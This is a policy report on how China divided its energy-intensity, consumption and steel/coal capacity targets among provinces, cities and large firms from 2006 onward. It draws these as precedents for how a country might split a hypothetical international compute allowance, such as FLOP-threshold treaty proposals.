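# China's energy targets and its steel and coal capacity cuts as precedents for dividing a compute allowance

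## What China limited, who set the limits, and what a compute allowance is

Since 2006 the Chinese government has set national targets for energy use and divided them among its provinces, which divide them again among cities, counties and large firms. From 2016 it also divided up large cuts in steel and coal capacity, the tonnage that plants and mines are rated to produce in a year. Together the two programmes provide a twenty-year record of how one government has split national limits among recipients that differ greatly in wealth and industry. Researchers in AI governance have proposed international limits on computing power, and a country that accepted a limit on its total would similarly have to divide it internally.

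### The plan and the agencies

China's numerical limits start in its five-year plans. *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the central government writes a national plan every five years with detailed guidelines for the economy, which the provinces use to write their own. The eleventh plan covered 2006 to 2010, and the fifteenth runs from 2026 to 2030. Some targets in a plan only express an expectation, while others are binding, which means that hitting or missing them counts in the official assessment of the leaders responsible.

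The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the orders that put binding targets into effect. Under its decision on saving energy, *国务院关于加强节能工作的决定* (2006), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, was to divide the national target among the provinces, and provincial governments were to divide their shares among cities, counties and the biggest energy users. A second State Council order, *国务院关于印发节能减排综合性工作方案的通知* (2007), made the head of each local government chiefly responsible for its targets and required every province to report to the State Council once a year.

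Each level of government in China decides how to divide the targets it receives among the governments and state-owned firms below it, so Beijing does not set a target for every county (Kostka and Goron 2020, *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China*). Drawing on 58 interviews from 2012 in three municipalities, Kostka and Goron found that some counties passed energy targets on to their townships, but most did not.

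The chain also reaches individual organisations. The Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *关于组织开展2025年度上海市重点单位报送能源利用状况报告…的通知* (2026), a notice to the city's large energy users, requires 930 organisations to report their energy use to the city. Each used at least 5,000 tonnes of coal equivalent in 2025, and five used more than 3 million tonnes.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which deals with industries and their plants, writes the rules for steel capacity swaps, under which a firm may build new capacity if it retires old capacity. It shares some of the energy work with the NDRC. In *关于组织开展2026年度重点行业能效、碳效领跑者企业推荐工作的通知*, the two agencies and the market regulator jointly asked provinces to nominate the most energy-efficient producers in 43 branches of industry.

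### Target responsibility and the veto

Binding targets have force because officials' careers depend on them. Under the target responsibility system, each level of government sets targets for the level below and judges its officials by the results. According to Kostka and Goron, superiors have run these yearly evaluations since the 1980s for goals such as gross domestic product (GDP) growth, and environmental goals were added in the 2000s. Officials who repeatedly miss a hard target may lose money, promotion or, at worst, their job. These personal, administrative penalties do not go through the courts, and the public may never hear of them.

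A few targets carry what officials call a "one-vote veto" (*yipiao foujue*). Missing one of them can spoil an official's whole assessment, however well the official did on everything else. The State Council's 2007 order gave this status to the energy and pollution targets, for government leaders and for the heads of firms. Later that year, Hu (2007) reported in the China Daily article *NDRC takes fight for green GDP to new level* that 40 of a province's 100 points depended on cutting energy use per unit of GDP, and that a province that failed had to halt its pending energy-intensive projects.

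The number of targets with veto status then grew. Kostka and Goron count five binding environmental targets in the 2006–2010 plan, nine in the next and twelve in the one after, most of them with veto status. The same officials were still assessed on economic growth, so a tight energy target could conflict with another part of their assessment. This conflict explains much of how local governments behaved.

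### Four things a government can limit

A government that wants less of something can limit a ratio, a total, capacity or output. China has used all four, and they work differently.

Energy intensity is the energy an economy consumes per unit of GDP. Chinese statisticians measure it in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) per 10,000 yuan. One tce is about 29.3 gigajoules of heat, and using it as a common unit lets them add coal, oil, gas and electricity together. A million tce is 1 Mtce.

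A hypothetical province with a GDP of 1,000 billion yuan uses 100 Mtce of energy a year, so its energy intensity is 1.0 tce per 10,000 yuan. Five years later, its GDP is 1,500 billion yuan and its energy use is 120 Mtce, so its intensity is 0.8. The province has met a target of cutting intensity by 20% while using 20% more energy. It would have exceeded a limit of 110 Mtce on total consumption.

In 2007, energy intensity in China as a whole fell by 3.66%, to 1.160 tce per 10,000 yuan, while total energy consumption rose by 7.84%, to 2,656 Mtce, according to official figures in Tanaka (2008), *省エネ・環境保護への取組み（２）*. Consumption rose despite the lower intensity because the economy grew, by about 12% as the two percentages imply.

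A ratio is just as sensitive to a slowdown. Li and colleagues looked at the provinces that missed their intensity targets for 2016–2020 and found that most had rising energy use, slow growth or both. In Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, intensity rose in that period. So a provincial leader can miss an intensity target for reasons that have little to do with energy policy. A limit on total consumption removes that dependence on GDP, but whoever sets it has to guess years ahead how fast each province will grow, and if the guess is too low, factories run short of power.

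The other pair is capacity and output. Suppose a steelworks has the capacity to make 10 million tonnes a year but makes 7 million. If the government orders it to retire 2 million tonnes of capacity, it can still make 7 million tonnes, or even raise production to 8 million. An output limit of 6 million tonnes would cut production immediately but leave every furnace in place, ready to start again when the limit lapsed. Capacity is easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a furnace is still there, while checking output requires honest records for the whole year.

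China set targets for capacity itself well before 2016. The State Council's 2007 order ends with a table of outdated plant to be retired by 2010, including 100 million tonnes of ironmaking capacity in blast furnaces smaller than 300 cubic metres and 55 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity in small converters and electric furnaces.

The main dates are these:

- **2006:** The eleventh five-year plan sets a binding target for energy intensity, a cut of about 20% by 2010.
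- **2010s:** Limits on total energy consumption join the intensity targets, first nationally and then province by province. The pair becomes known as dual control of energy.
- **2016:** The State Council orders large cuts in steel and coal capacity.
- **2021:** Many provinces ration electricity to factories, some of them in order to stay within their energy targets.
- **2026:** Carbon targets take over from energy targets in the yearly assessment of provinces, and MIIT brings in new swap rules for steel.

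The limit on total consumption was weaker at first than this list suggests. Scientific American's *China Unveils Green Targets* reported that the 2011–2015 plan would cap energy use at 4 billion tce, the first such figure in any plan. But the glossary entry *energy dual control scheme* describes the plan as having only "urged" a cap, when the intensity target was already binding. The carbon system is meant to have both limits from the start. Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) describes dual control of total emissions and their intensity.

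### Proposed limits on computing power

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. The compute used to train a model is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Many proposals count chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

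In this report, a compute allowance is a ceiling on the AI computing power that a country may hold or use, which the country must divide among its own users. A ceiling on what a country holds limits its capacity and is most naturally measured in H100-equivalents, while a ceiling on what it uses limits the total operations it performs, measured in FLOP per year. One can be roughly converted into the other. An H100 running at full speed all year performs about 3 × 10²² operations, so a country with 100,000 of them could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁷. In practice, chips do less because they spend time idle or waiting for data.

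Most published proposals limit something narrower. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that would enforce these lines:

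| What the draft limits | Unit | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | FLOP | above 10²⁴ | prohibited |
| Training a new model | FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ | needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | FLOP | above 10²³ | prohibited |
| A connected group of AI chips | H100-equivalents | more than 16 | allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

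The upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit on chip clusters reinforces the limits on training. By the draft's estimate, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Running existing models would remain legal.

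*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and data centres that would block any training run above a critical threshold, also measured in FLOP.

Thresholds of this kind give a government no total to divide, because every laboratory faces the same limit and one laboratory's training run does not reduce what the others may use. The draft treaty's articles on training and on moving chips into monitored sites do not limit how many chips a country may run there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that two, the draft treaty and the pause button, do cap chip production. A production cap would make chips scarce for everyone, but it would not by itself assign each country a share.

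*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security hardware that could verify and enforce rules on AI chips, comes nearest to a national ceiling. It lists caps on the total compute deployed in data centres among the ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead of the rest. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give a different reason why limits might widen. They argue that if an existing model could do catastrophic harm simply by being run, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. A limit on training runs alone would then not be enough, and a limit on total compute would become easier to imagine.

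No international limit on AI computing power was in force in December 2026, either on training runs or on national totals. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) places international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and says they depend on technical mechanisms, such as metering built into chips, that are not yet good enough. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still treated a regime of training thresholds as an option for governments to keep open.

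American export controls restrict which AI chips China can buy, but they are one country's rules about sales, and they are based on how advanced a chip is. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) criticise that criterion and want Washington to look at total compute instead.

The compute allowance is hypothetical. Researchers have already studied which countries would agree to what and how anyone would verify it, but they have paid less attention to how a country would divide its allowance among domestic users and who would decide. Suppose a treaty gave a country one million H100-equivalents. Its AI companies would want them to train new models, its cloud providers would want them to serve customers, and universities, hospitals and the armed forces would also have claims. Some of these users would already own more chips than any plausible share would allow,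 and others would not exist yet.

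## How national energy targets were divided among provinces, cities and industries

The central government adopted its first binding target for energy intensity, a cut of about 20% between 2005 and 2010, before deciding how to divide it among regions and industries, or between better technology and a shift towards lighter industry. Zhou Dadi, who then headed the NDRC's Energy Research Institute, made this point in a paper for the Energy Foundation's *地区实施 20%节能目标研讨会* (2006), a forum on how the regions could meet the target. He described the 20% as first of all a political decision, based on a broad judgement of what China needed and what was technically possible. The NDRC changed its approach to dividing the targets with each new plan.

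### Nearly the same cut for everyone, 2006–2010

The NDRC began by asking the 31 provinces, including large cities and autonomous regions of the same rank, what they would accept. According to Kostka and Goron, fifteen offered the national figure of 20%, twelve offered less and four offered more. The NDRC asked the twelve to match the national figure or at least move towards it, and after another round of talks all of them except Tibet raised their offers. The central government then signed agreements with 30 provinces and several of its own large firms, as Beijing Review (2007) reported.

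Some provinces that had bid for large cuts later regretted it. Jilin had taken on a cut of 30%, and Shanxi and Inner Mongolia 25% each. In 2010, the last year of the plan, the government lowered all three targets to 22% (Ohshita, Price and Tian, 2011, *Target Allocation Methodology for China's Provinces*).

After those changes, 19 provinces had a target of 20%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Indicators of Energy Consumption in the Eleventh Five-year Plan by Region*. Four had a target of 22%, and seven had targets between 12% and 17%. Those seven included Guangdong, which already used little energy relative to the size of its economy. The government assessed Xinjiang separately.

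Provinces with very different energy intensities were sometimes given the same percentage target. Ningxia, a small region in the north-west, used 4.14 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) per 10,000 yuan of GDP in 2005, while Beijing used 0.79. Both had to cut that figure by 20%. Ningxia's cut came to 0.83 tce per 10,000 yuan, more than Beijing's entire energy intensity. It isn't obvious which of them had the harder target. An economy that uses a lot of energy may have more cheap savings to find. But industry used 85% of Ningxia's energy and only 42% of Beijing's, according to Ohshita and colleagues' figures for 2007, so Beijing could achieve much of its cut just by letting its offices and shops grow faster than its factories.

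One speaker at the 2006 forum had already advised the government to set different targets for different provinces, cities and counties, and to make them more concrete at each lower level (slides in Energy Foundation, 2006). Another speaker, Tang (2006), an official in the State Council's research office, wanted the division to allow for differences in regional development. He also complained that many local governments treated GDP growth as a hard target and energy saving as a soft one.

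### Five groups, 2011–2015

The national target for the next plan was 16%. This time the State Council listed the factors that should count in dividing it: level of economic development, industrial structure, potential for saving energy, environmental capacity and the national plan for where industry should be located. It did not assign them weights.

The NDRC sorted the provinces into five groups. Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Guangdong, all rich and coastal, had to cut energy intensity by 18%. Beijing, Hebei, Liaoning and Shandong had to cut it by 17%, and twelve provinces had to meet the national figure of 16%. The target was 15% for six western provinces, including Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and 10% for Hainan, Tibet, Qinghai and Xinjiang.

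The provinces had learned from the previous round and lobbied hard before these numbers came out. Kostka and Goron describe a dispute over fairness. Central and western provinces argued that the east had grown rich on their cheap energy and labour, so it should now do more of the energy saving. Eastern provinces replied that they were already efficient, and that a tonne of coal would be cheaper to save in the west. In a public letter of December 2010, Guangdong's government pointed out that the province's energy intensity was only 60% of the national average. Shandong complained that half of the 14 million tonnes of fertiliser it made each year went to other provinces, while the energy used to make it counted against Shandong.

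Late in this plan, the State Council began to limit the provinces' total energy consumption. For 2014 and 2015, it gave every province except Tibet a ceiling on the average yearly growth of its energy use, from 2.2% in Shandong to 6.0% in Hainan. These ceilings allowed total increases of about 4.5% and 12% over the two years. The lowest and highest ceilings seem to make allowance for poverty and small size, but the differences in between are harder to explain. For example, Jilin's ceiling was 4.5%, while neighbouring Liaoning's was 2.8%.

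### Two limits for each province, 2016–2020

In the plan for 2016–2020, the State Council gave each province a target for cutting energy intensity and a limit, in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), on how much its yearly energy use could rise between 2015 and 2020. The national targets were to cut intensity by 15% and keep energy consumption within 5 billion tce. The provincial intensity targets again fell into five groups, this time ranging from 10% to 17%.

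Six contrasting provinces show how the treatment changed from plan to plan. The figures for 2006–2010 are the revised ones.

| Province | Intensity cut, 2006–10 | Intensity cut, 2011–15 | Ceiling on yearly growth in energy use, 2014–15 | Intensity cut, 2016–20 | Permitted increase in energy use, 2016–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | 20% | 18% | 2.5% | 17% | 34.8 Mtce (12% of 2015 use) |
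| Guangdong | 16% | 18% | 2.9% | 17% | 36.5 Mtce (12%) |
| Sichuan | 20% | 16% | 3.1% | 16% | 30.2 Mtce (15%) |
| Inner Mongolia | 22% | 15% | 3.5% | 14% | 35.7 Mtce (19%) |
| Ningxia | 20% | 15% | 3.5% | 14% | 15.0 Mtce (28%) |
| Hainan | 12% | 10% | 6.0% | 10% | 6.6 Mtce (34%) |

Each province kept a quota equal to its 2015 energy consumption, so none had to cut its use, and the State Council divided only the growth. It shared out 680 million tce this way, about 14% of the 5 billion tce total, and allocated the rest by grandfathering, which means giving out quotas in proportion to past use.

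Every province could have stayed within its own limit while their combined consumption, measured by provincial figures, exceeded the national cap. The permitted increases of the 30 provinces with figures (Tibet had none) sum to 680 million tce. National statisticians put China's 2015 consumption at about 4.3 billion tce, so adding the increases gives 4.98 billion, just under the cap. But the provincial figures for 2015 in the State Council's table sum to 4.47 billion, and adding the increases to that gives 5.15 billion, about 3% over the cap.

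The State Council did not explain the mismatch and only ordered statisticians to bring the figures broadly into line. The most likely explanation is the way the figures are compiled. Provincial and national totals are calculated separately, so they need not agree. Large amounts of coal and electricity cross provincial borders, and two provinces can count some of the same energy, as can happen when a firm has plants in both. Firms also report their own consumption, and Kostka and Goron found that calculation methods vary across the country. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributed in 2015.

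Dividing the increase in consumption rather than the total limited the effect of errors in provincial statistics. If a province overstated its consumption by 4% in both 2015 and 2020, the overstatement nearly cancels out of the change between the two years. To divide the 5 billion total, planners would first have had to settle which provinces' figures were right.

**Which of the two limits matters?** That depends on how fast the province grows. Suppose a province used *E* tonnes in the base year, may increase that by *ΔE*, and must cut its intensity by a fraction *c*. The limit on consumption lets energy use grow by a factor of 1 + *ΔE*/*E*, whatever happens to GDP. The intensity target lets energy use grow by the growth factor of GDP multiplied by 1 − *c*. Over five years of growth at a yearly rate *g*, the two limits allow the same amount of energy when

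(1 + *g*)⁵ × (1 − *c*) = 1 + *ΔE*/*E*

and so

*g* = [(1 + *ΔE*/*E*) / (1 − *c*)]^(1/5) − 1.

Jiangsu used 302.35 million tonnes of coal equivalent (Mtce) in 2015. Over the next five years, it could add up to 34.8 Mtce and had to cut its energy intensity, or energy use per unit of GDP, by 17%. Its energy use could thus grow by a factor of 1.115. Dividing by 0.83 gives GDP growth by a factor of 1.343, or about 6.1% a year, at which both limits allow the same energy use. If GDP grew faster, the consumption limit would be the tighter of the two. At 7.5% a year, for instance, the intensity target would allow an extra 58 Mtce, but the consumption limit would allow only 34.8. At 5%, the intensity target would allow only 18 Mtce, so the province could not use its full permitted increase. The same calculation for Ningxia gives 8.2% a year, so its economy could grow considerably faster than Jiangsu's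 before the consumption limit became the tighter one.

By the same calculation, the two limits meet at a growth rate between 6% and 7% in 22 of the 30 provinces. The rates range from 5.5% in Shanghai to 8.3% in Hainan. The national targets meet at about 6.5%, which was also the government's growth target for those years. The NDRC never published its method, but these numbers suggest that it chose an intensity cut for each province, assumed that most provinces would grow at roughly the national rate, calculated the permitted increase in energy use from there, and then raised it for a few small or poor provinces.

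The provinces planned to grow faster than the rate at which their energy consumption limit and energy intensity target would require the same cut in intensity. For Hunan that rate was 6.6% a year, but Kostka and Goron report a growth target of 8.5%. To grow that fast within its consumption limit, Hunan would have had to cut its energy intensity by about 23%, although its official intensity target was 16%. Shandong faced a similar squeeze, because it planned on 7.5% growth and its two limits matched at 5.9%. If provinces like these grew as planned, the consumption limit amounted to a second, much stricter intensity target.

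### From Jiangsu to its thirteen cities

Provinces had to divide their targets in turn. Documents from Jiangsu, one of the largest provinces, show that it required energy intensity cuts of 17% or 18% from 11 of its 13 cities, and 10% from Lianyungang and Suqian. Kostka and Goron attribute the lower target to the two cities' heavy industry. Suzhou received the largest permitted increase in energy consumption, 6.26 Mtce, which was about a fifth of the total increase allotted to cities. Suqian received the smallest, 0.47 Mtce. Lianyungang had the same intensity target as Suqian but was allowed more than three times as large an increase in consumption.

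The 13 cities' increases sum to 29.98 Mtce. Beijing had allowed Jiangsu 34.8 Mtce, a figure the province gives in a note below the city table. The provincial government did not explain what happened to the other 4.8 Mtce, about 14% of the total. It may have held this back for big projects or in case some cities overshot.

Jiangsu limited the growth of each city's total energy use without having a verified figure for that total. Under the national statistical rules, the central government checks and publishes each province's total energy consumption, but for cities the province publishes only the consumption of larger industrial firms. Jiangsu used the firms' consumption as a stand-in, adjusted it for each city's stage of development, expected changes in the city's economy and the province's plans for the region, and promised to revise the limits once its statisticians had confirmed the 2015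 totals.

Other places set higher targets at each lower level of government. Hunan province had to cut energy intensity by 16% over 2011–2015, while the target was 18% for Chenzhou, one of its municipalities, and 22% for Zixing, which is under Chenzhou. Kostka and Goron explain this as insurance, because an official who asks for more than he needs can still meet his own target if some of his subordinates fail. Lower-level officials resented the practice, and those with a reputation for competence complained that they were given heavier targets because of that reputation, which they called "whipping the fast ox".

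Some local governments set their yearly targets by simple arithmetic. One county in Chenzhou, Hunan, set itself a cut of 3.43% every year, which compounds to 16% over five years. A neighbouring county started at 5% and lowered the yearly cut to 3.5%, because its officials expected the easy savings to run out. Rucheng, also in Chenzhou, first published the same target for all its townships to see how they would react, then lowered it slightly for those that objected.

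### Benchmarks, large users and new projects

Besides dividing targets by territory, the State Council's plan for 2016–2020 set national benchmarks for each of several industries' energy use per tonne of product. Steelmakers were to go from 572 kilograms of coal equivalent per tonne to 560, and makers of cement clinker from 112 to 105. Aluminium smelters were to cut their electricity use from 13,350 kilowatt-hours per tonne to 13,200. Jiangsu's government set stricter figures for its own plants, such as 540 kilograms for steel and 95 for clinker.

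Engineers can measure a benchmark of this kind, and unlike energy per unit of GDP, it doesn't change with prices. But the benchmarks fell only slightly, by 2% for steel, 1% for aluminium and 6% for clinker, while the plan's target was an 18% fall in energy per unit of industrial value added. Most of the reduction therefore had to come from other changes, chiefly making fewer energy-intensive goods and more high-value ones.

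In the Energy Foundation's forum papers of 2006, Yao Yufang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences modelled how China could reach its target of cutting energy intensity by 20%. Her most ambitious scenario achieved a cut of 19.1%. Better technology accounted for 5.9 percentage points of that cut and changes in the mix of products for 4. The other 9.2 points came from shifts between industries, which a steel benchmark does nothing to bring about.

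Large energy users also had their own targets. In the first plan the NDRC ran a programme for the thousand biggest industrial consumers, which together were to save 100 Mtce by 2010. It based each firm's target on its industry and whatever officials knew about its equipment. Ohshita and colleagues compare this with Britain and the Netherlands, where governments and industries first studied how much each sector could save and then negotiated over the results. The NDRC skipped that stage because it had no time.

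For 2011–2015 the State Council widened the programme to about ten thousand organisations, including those that used as little as 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year. They were to save 250 million tce, more than a third of the national target of 670 million. Local authorities checked the results every year, and a firm that missed its target had to undergo an energy audit and correct its failings by a deadline. In the next plan, the State Council divided the assessments by the size of the user. The central government would assess roughly a hundred of the largest users, provinces a thousand and cities ten thousand, and each user would manage its consumption against a yearly energy budget.

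A large steelworks thus counted towards its city's consumption limit, its industry's benchmark and its own firm-level target. These sometimes conflicted. An interviewee in Jiangsu told Kostka and Goron in 2019 that local governments now had limits on total consumption but relied on industry to meet them, while industry's own targets were still for intensity. A mayor could therefore need a factory to burn less coal even after the factory had met its own target.

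Local governments had the most control over plants that had not yet been built. Under energy-saving review, officials examine how much energy a proposed project will use before it can go ahead. In its 2011 plan, the State Council called the review an important way to control each region's energy use. If a project failed the review, the State Council barred officials from approving it or letting construction start, banks from lending to it, and utilities from supplying it with water or electricity.

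Through the review, officials apply a province's allowance to individual factories. A scheme for improving dual control, which the NDRC drew up and the State Council approved in 2021, divided these decisions by project size. The NDRC and other ministries would advise provinces directly on energy-intensive, high-emission projects that would add at least 50,000 tce a year, and provinces would handle smaller ones themselves. Suqian's permitted increase for 2016–2020 would have covered nine projects that each added 50,000 tce a year, if nothing else in the city used any more energy. Under the 2021 scheme, provinces that were behind on their intensity targets also had to slow down or limit approvals of energy-intensive projects. Any they did approve had to come with an equal or larger cut in energy use elsewhere.

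### What a formula would have given

The NDRC could have divided the intensity targets by calculation. Before the 2011–2015 plan, Ohshita and colleagues from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the NDRC's Energy Research Institute developed a method for this. They adapted it from one the European Union had used to divide its emissions target under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol among its 15 members.

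The method splits each province's energy use into industry, homes and everything else, which is mostly transport, services and farming. Provinces with energy-intensive industry have to save more energy in that sector. Home energy use per person, corrected for the weather, moves towards a common level across the country, so that people in poor provinces can eventually heat and cool their homes as well as people in rich ones. Poorer provinces get an additional energy allowance for services and transport. The researchers then add up each province's three parts, divide the total by the GDP they expect the province to have in the final year, and check that the provincial results combine to meet the national target.

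They ran the method with different priorities. The first scenario looks mainly at each province's potential to save energy, and assumes that recent growth trends continue. The second also looks at potential but gives all provinces the same underlying growth in energy use. The third goes by wealth, measured as GDP per person. In an update for the official 16% target, Ohshita and Price (2011), in *Target Allocation for China’s Provinces*, set the results beside the NDRC's draft figures, which became the final ones. For the same six provinces as before, the intensity cuts are:

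| Province | By potential and recent trends | By potential, with equal growth | By wealth | Official target, 2011–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | 17% | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| Guangdong | 14% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Sichuan | 14% | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| Inner Mongolia | 18% | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Ningxia | 19% | 21% | 16% | 15% |
| Hainan | 5% | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The calculated provincial cuts range from 5% to 21%, while the official ones range from 10% to 18%. Some official targets fit one of the scenarios. Guangdong's 18%, for example, makes sense if rich provinces should do more, but not if efficient ones should do less. Other targets fit none of the scenarios. Sichuan's was higher than in any of them, although the province was poor and only moderately energy-intensive. Inner Mongolia had a high GDP per person and some of the country's most energy-intensive industry, but got a lower target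 than any scenario gave it. Ohshita and Price wondered whether the planners had set aside some coal-rich provinces for heavy industry, but no official had said so.

The calculated targets also had weaknesses. Ohshita and colleagues could not get provincial data on how much energy steel mills used per tonne, so they judged industrial potential from energy per yuan of output, which also depends on what a province makes and the prices it gets. Their main scenarios assumed that every province's GDP would grow at the same rate, and when they tried different rates for different provinces, the targets varied very widely. The targets also depended on the scenario. For Gansu, a poor province with inefficient industry, the target would be a 17% cut if based on potential for savings and a 9% cut if based on wealth. A planner who uses a formula has to decide openly which of these matters more, and needs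 some basis other than the formula for deciding.

### Why the planners kept it simple

Kostka and Goron studied how officials divided the targets. They collected plans and targets from every level of government and added two interviews in 2019 to the 58 from 2012. They found no published method. Senior officials said they had considered each province's development, industry, technology and resources, but never explained how. Most provinces received similar targets. In the 2011–2015 plan, 22 of the 31 provinces had intensity targets within one percentage point of the national figure, and in the next plan 19 did.

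Differences within provinces were often just as small. In 2011–2015, Shandong gave all its cities the same 17% reduction target, and Jinan, the provincial capital, gave that target to all ten of its counties and districts, urban and rural alike. Shandong varied its targets a little more in the following plan, but Kostka and Goron could not make sense of the pattern. Qingdao, a wealthy port, had to cut by 16%, while Heze, a rural area with a fifth of Qingdao's GDP per person, had to cut by 17%.

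This evidence is stronger on the results than on the reasons for them, because the targets are published but almost all the interviews come from three municipalities in a single year. The permitted increases for 2016–2020 range from 9% of 2015 consumption in Shanghai to 34% in Hainan, but much of that range follows from the intensity targets. If two provinces' economies both grow at 6.5% a year, the one required to cut energy intensity by 17% can use about 14% more energy after five years, and the one required to cut it by 10% can use 23% more. Apart from a few provinces such as Ningxia and Hainan, the planners seem to have treated the provinces as much alike when setting permitted increases as when setting intensity targets.

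The government eventually conceded part of the criticism. In the preamble to the 2021 scheme, which the State Council approved, it admitted that dual control had offered too few measures suited to different regions. Planners were to base the next division of targets mainly on energy productivity (GDP per unit of energy). They were also to weigh each province's development, role in national plans, industries, current energy use, potential for savings, natural resources, environmental quality, energy infrastructure and record in the previous plan. When they divided total consumption, they were to favour provinces that used energy efficiently and were growing fast. That would help places like Guangdong, whereas the 2016–2020 targets had been relatively generous to Ningxia, which had the highest energy intensity of any province in 2010. But the scheme again gave no weights for these factors,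 so nobody outside the NDRC could have used it to calculate a province's target.

The most practical reason planners worked this way was that they did not trust their data. The director of one municipal economic commission told Kostka and Goron that he couldn't verify what firms said about their energy use, because he had neither detailed figures for each firm nor benchmarks for each industry. A water official in the same municipality was the only person in his bureau who dealt with water management, and he had no time to visit factories. He described his job as sitting in the office and playing with words. Offices like these would have little use for a formula that needs a dozen indicators for every county, and if the counties supplied the indicators themselves, they could manipulate them.

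Simple targets also prevented some arguments. In 2012, county leaders in Weifang, a municipality in Shandong, met to divide its energy target. Shouguang, which had a lot of industry, wanted a lower target because it had more work to do, while farming counties such as Fangzi wanted lower targets because they had little industry in which to save energy. Both arguments were reasonable, and the committee settled on targets that barely differed. Ohshita and Price similarly thought the NDRC's narrow range of provincial targets was "more politically feasible" than their own, although it reflected real conditions less well.

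The common figure was hardest on the places it suited least. Some local officials told Kostka and Goron that their targets were impossible, and one director in Shanxi said in 2010 that he had no choice but to play with the numbers. Using a simple common figure didn't end the bargaining either. Provinces opened with low offers because they expected the NDRC to push them up, and the NDRC held something back because it expected them to resist. Some governments in Hunan saved less energy than they could have, to leave themselves easy gains for the next plan.

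The narrow range of provincial targets limited what a province could gain by lobbying. Before the 2011–2015 plan, Ningxia asked for an energy-intensity reduction target of 2.1%. The NDRC gave it 15%, only one percentage point below both the national figure and the lowest of Ohshita and Price's three results for the province.

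## Reserves, exemptions and trade in energy quotas

Late in 2020, officials in Zhejiang restricted electricity use to keep the province within its limit on total energy consumption, which greatly inconvenienced residents. Dialogue Earth's *Without a carbon cap, you can't provide strong support for a carbon peak* describes this case and reports a complaint from other provinces that the central government was siting energy-hungry projects there to serve the whole country, then counting the projects' energy use against the local quota.

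In September 2021, as factories in many provinces were losing power, the NDRC admitted in its scheme for improving dual control that its control of total energy consumption lacked flexibility. The scheme, which the State Council had approved, kept the limit but gave provinces five kinds of relief from it.

| Device | What triggers it | Who decides | Effect on the province's account |
|---|---|---|---|
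| Second, higher intensity target | The province cuts energy intensity far enough to reach it | The NDRC sets both levels; the rest is automatic | No test of total consumption for that five-year plan |
| National reserve | A major national project or renewable development needs energy | Central government | Extra quota, from an amount held back nationally |
| Relief for national projects | The central leadership approves a project that starts production within the plan period | Central government, with a filing to the State Council | Some or all of the project's energy drops out |
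| Renewable power | The province beats the higher of its two targets for renewable electricity | Automatic, from power and certificate data | Renewable power above the lower target drops out of the total |
| Purchase from another province | The buyer lacks quota but is meeting its basic intensity target; the seller has a surplus | The two provinces agree, then the central government adjusts their limits | The buyer's ceiling rises and the seller's falls |

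The NDRC also let a province that was on pace for its five-year targets count as having met its targets for the year, and the central government could revise targets mid-plan if necessary.

### Two intensity targets

Under the scheme, each province must meet a basic intensity target, and the NDRC sets a higher "incentive" target. The scheme does not specify how much higher.

Jiangsu's limits for 2016–2020 show how much the waiver could matter. If the province had had an incentive target of 18% as well as its basic target of 17%, and its economy had grown by 7.5% a year, it could have met the incentive target while adding about 54 Mtce to its yearly energy use. It would still have passed, despite exceeding its ceiling by 19 Mtce.

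There is a good case for the waiver, because a province that outgrows the planners' forecast while becoming more efficient has done roughly what they wanted. But the ceiling is the tighter limit only for fast-growing provinces, so the waiver removes it in many cases where it would have made a difference.

### The reserve and the national projects

The State Council allocated nearly all of the 2016–2020 total, which left almost nothing for unforeseen projects. A big plant could upset a small province's plan. A plant using 3 Mtce a year, like the largest users in Shanghai, would have taken almost half of Hainan's permitted increase for the five years.

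The reserve and the project relief both deal with this problem, but they affect the national total differently. Quota from the reserve is already part of the total, so the total holds if every province keeps to its limit. Energy waived through project relief is not counted, so national consumption rises by that amount without any province exceeding its limit. Officials are to consider the national targets before they grant relief, but the scheme sets no maximum on how much they can waive and does not specify the size of the reserve.

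The reserve soon became hard to define, because a reserve is a share of some total and there was no longer a published national total. According to S&P Global's *China refines dual-control scheme* (2022), the State Council's work plan of January 2022 set no national cap on energy consumption for 2021–2025 and gave provinces more room to set and adjust their own targets. Officials would assess the intensity target only once, at the end of the five years.

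Provinces copied the project exemption for their own cities. When Shaanxi's planning commission (陕西省发展改革委) assesses its cities, it excludes energy used by projects that are in national plans or that the provincial leadership has designated as major. That energy still counts in the province's own assessment unless Beijing also exempts it, so Shaanxi could miss its target even if every city met its own. In January 2025, Zhejiang's government set a goal of getting about 24% of the province's energy from non-fossil sources, excluding energy used as raw material and projects that it listed separately.

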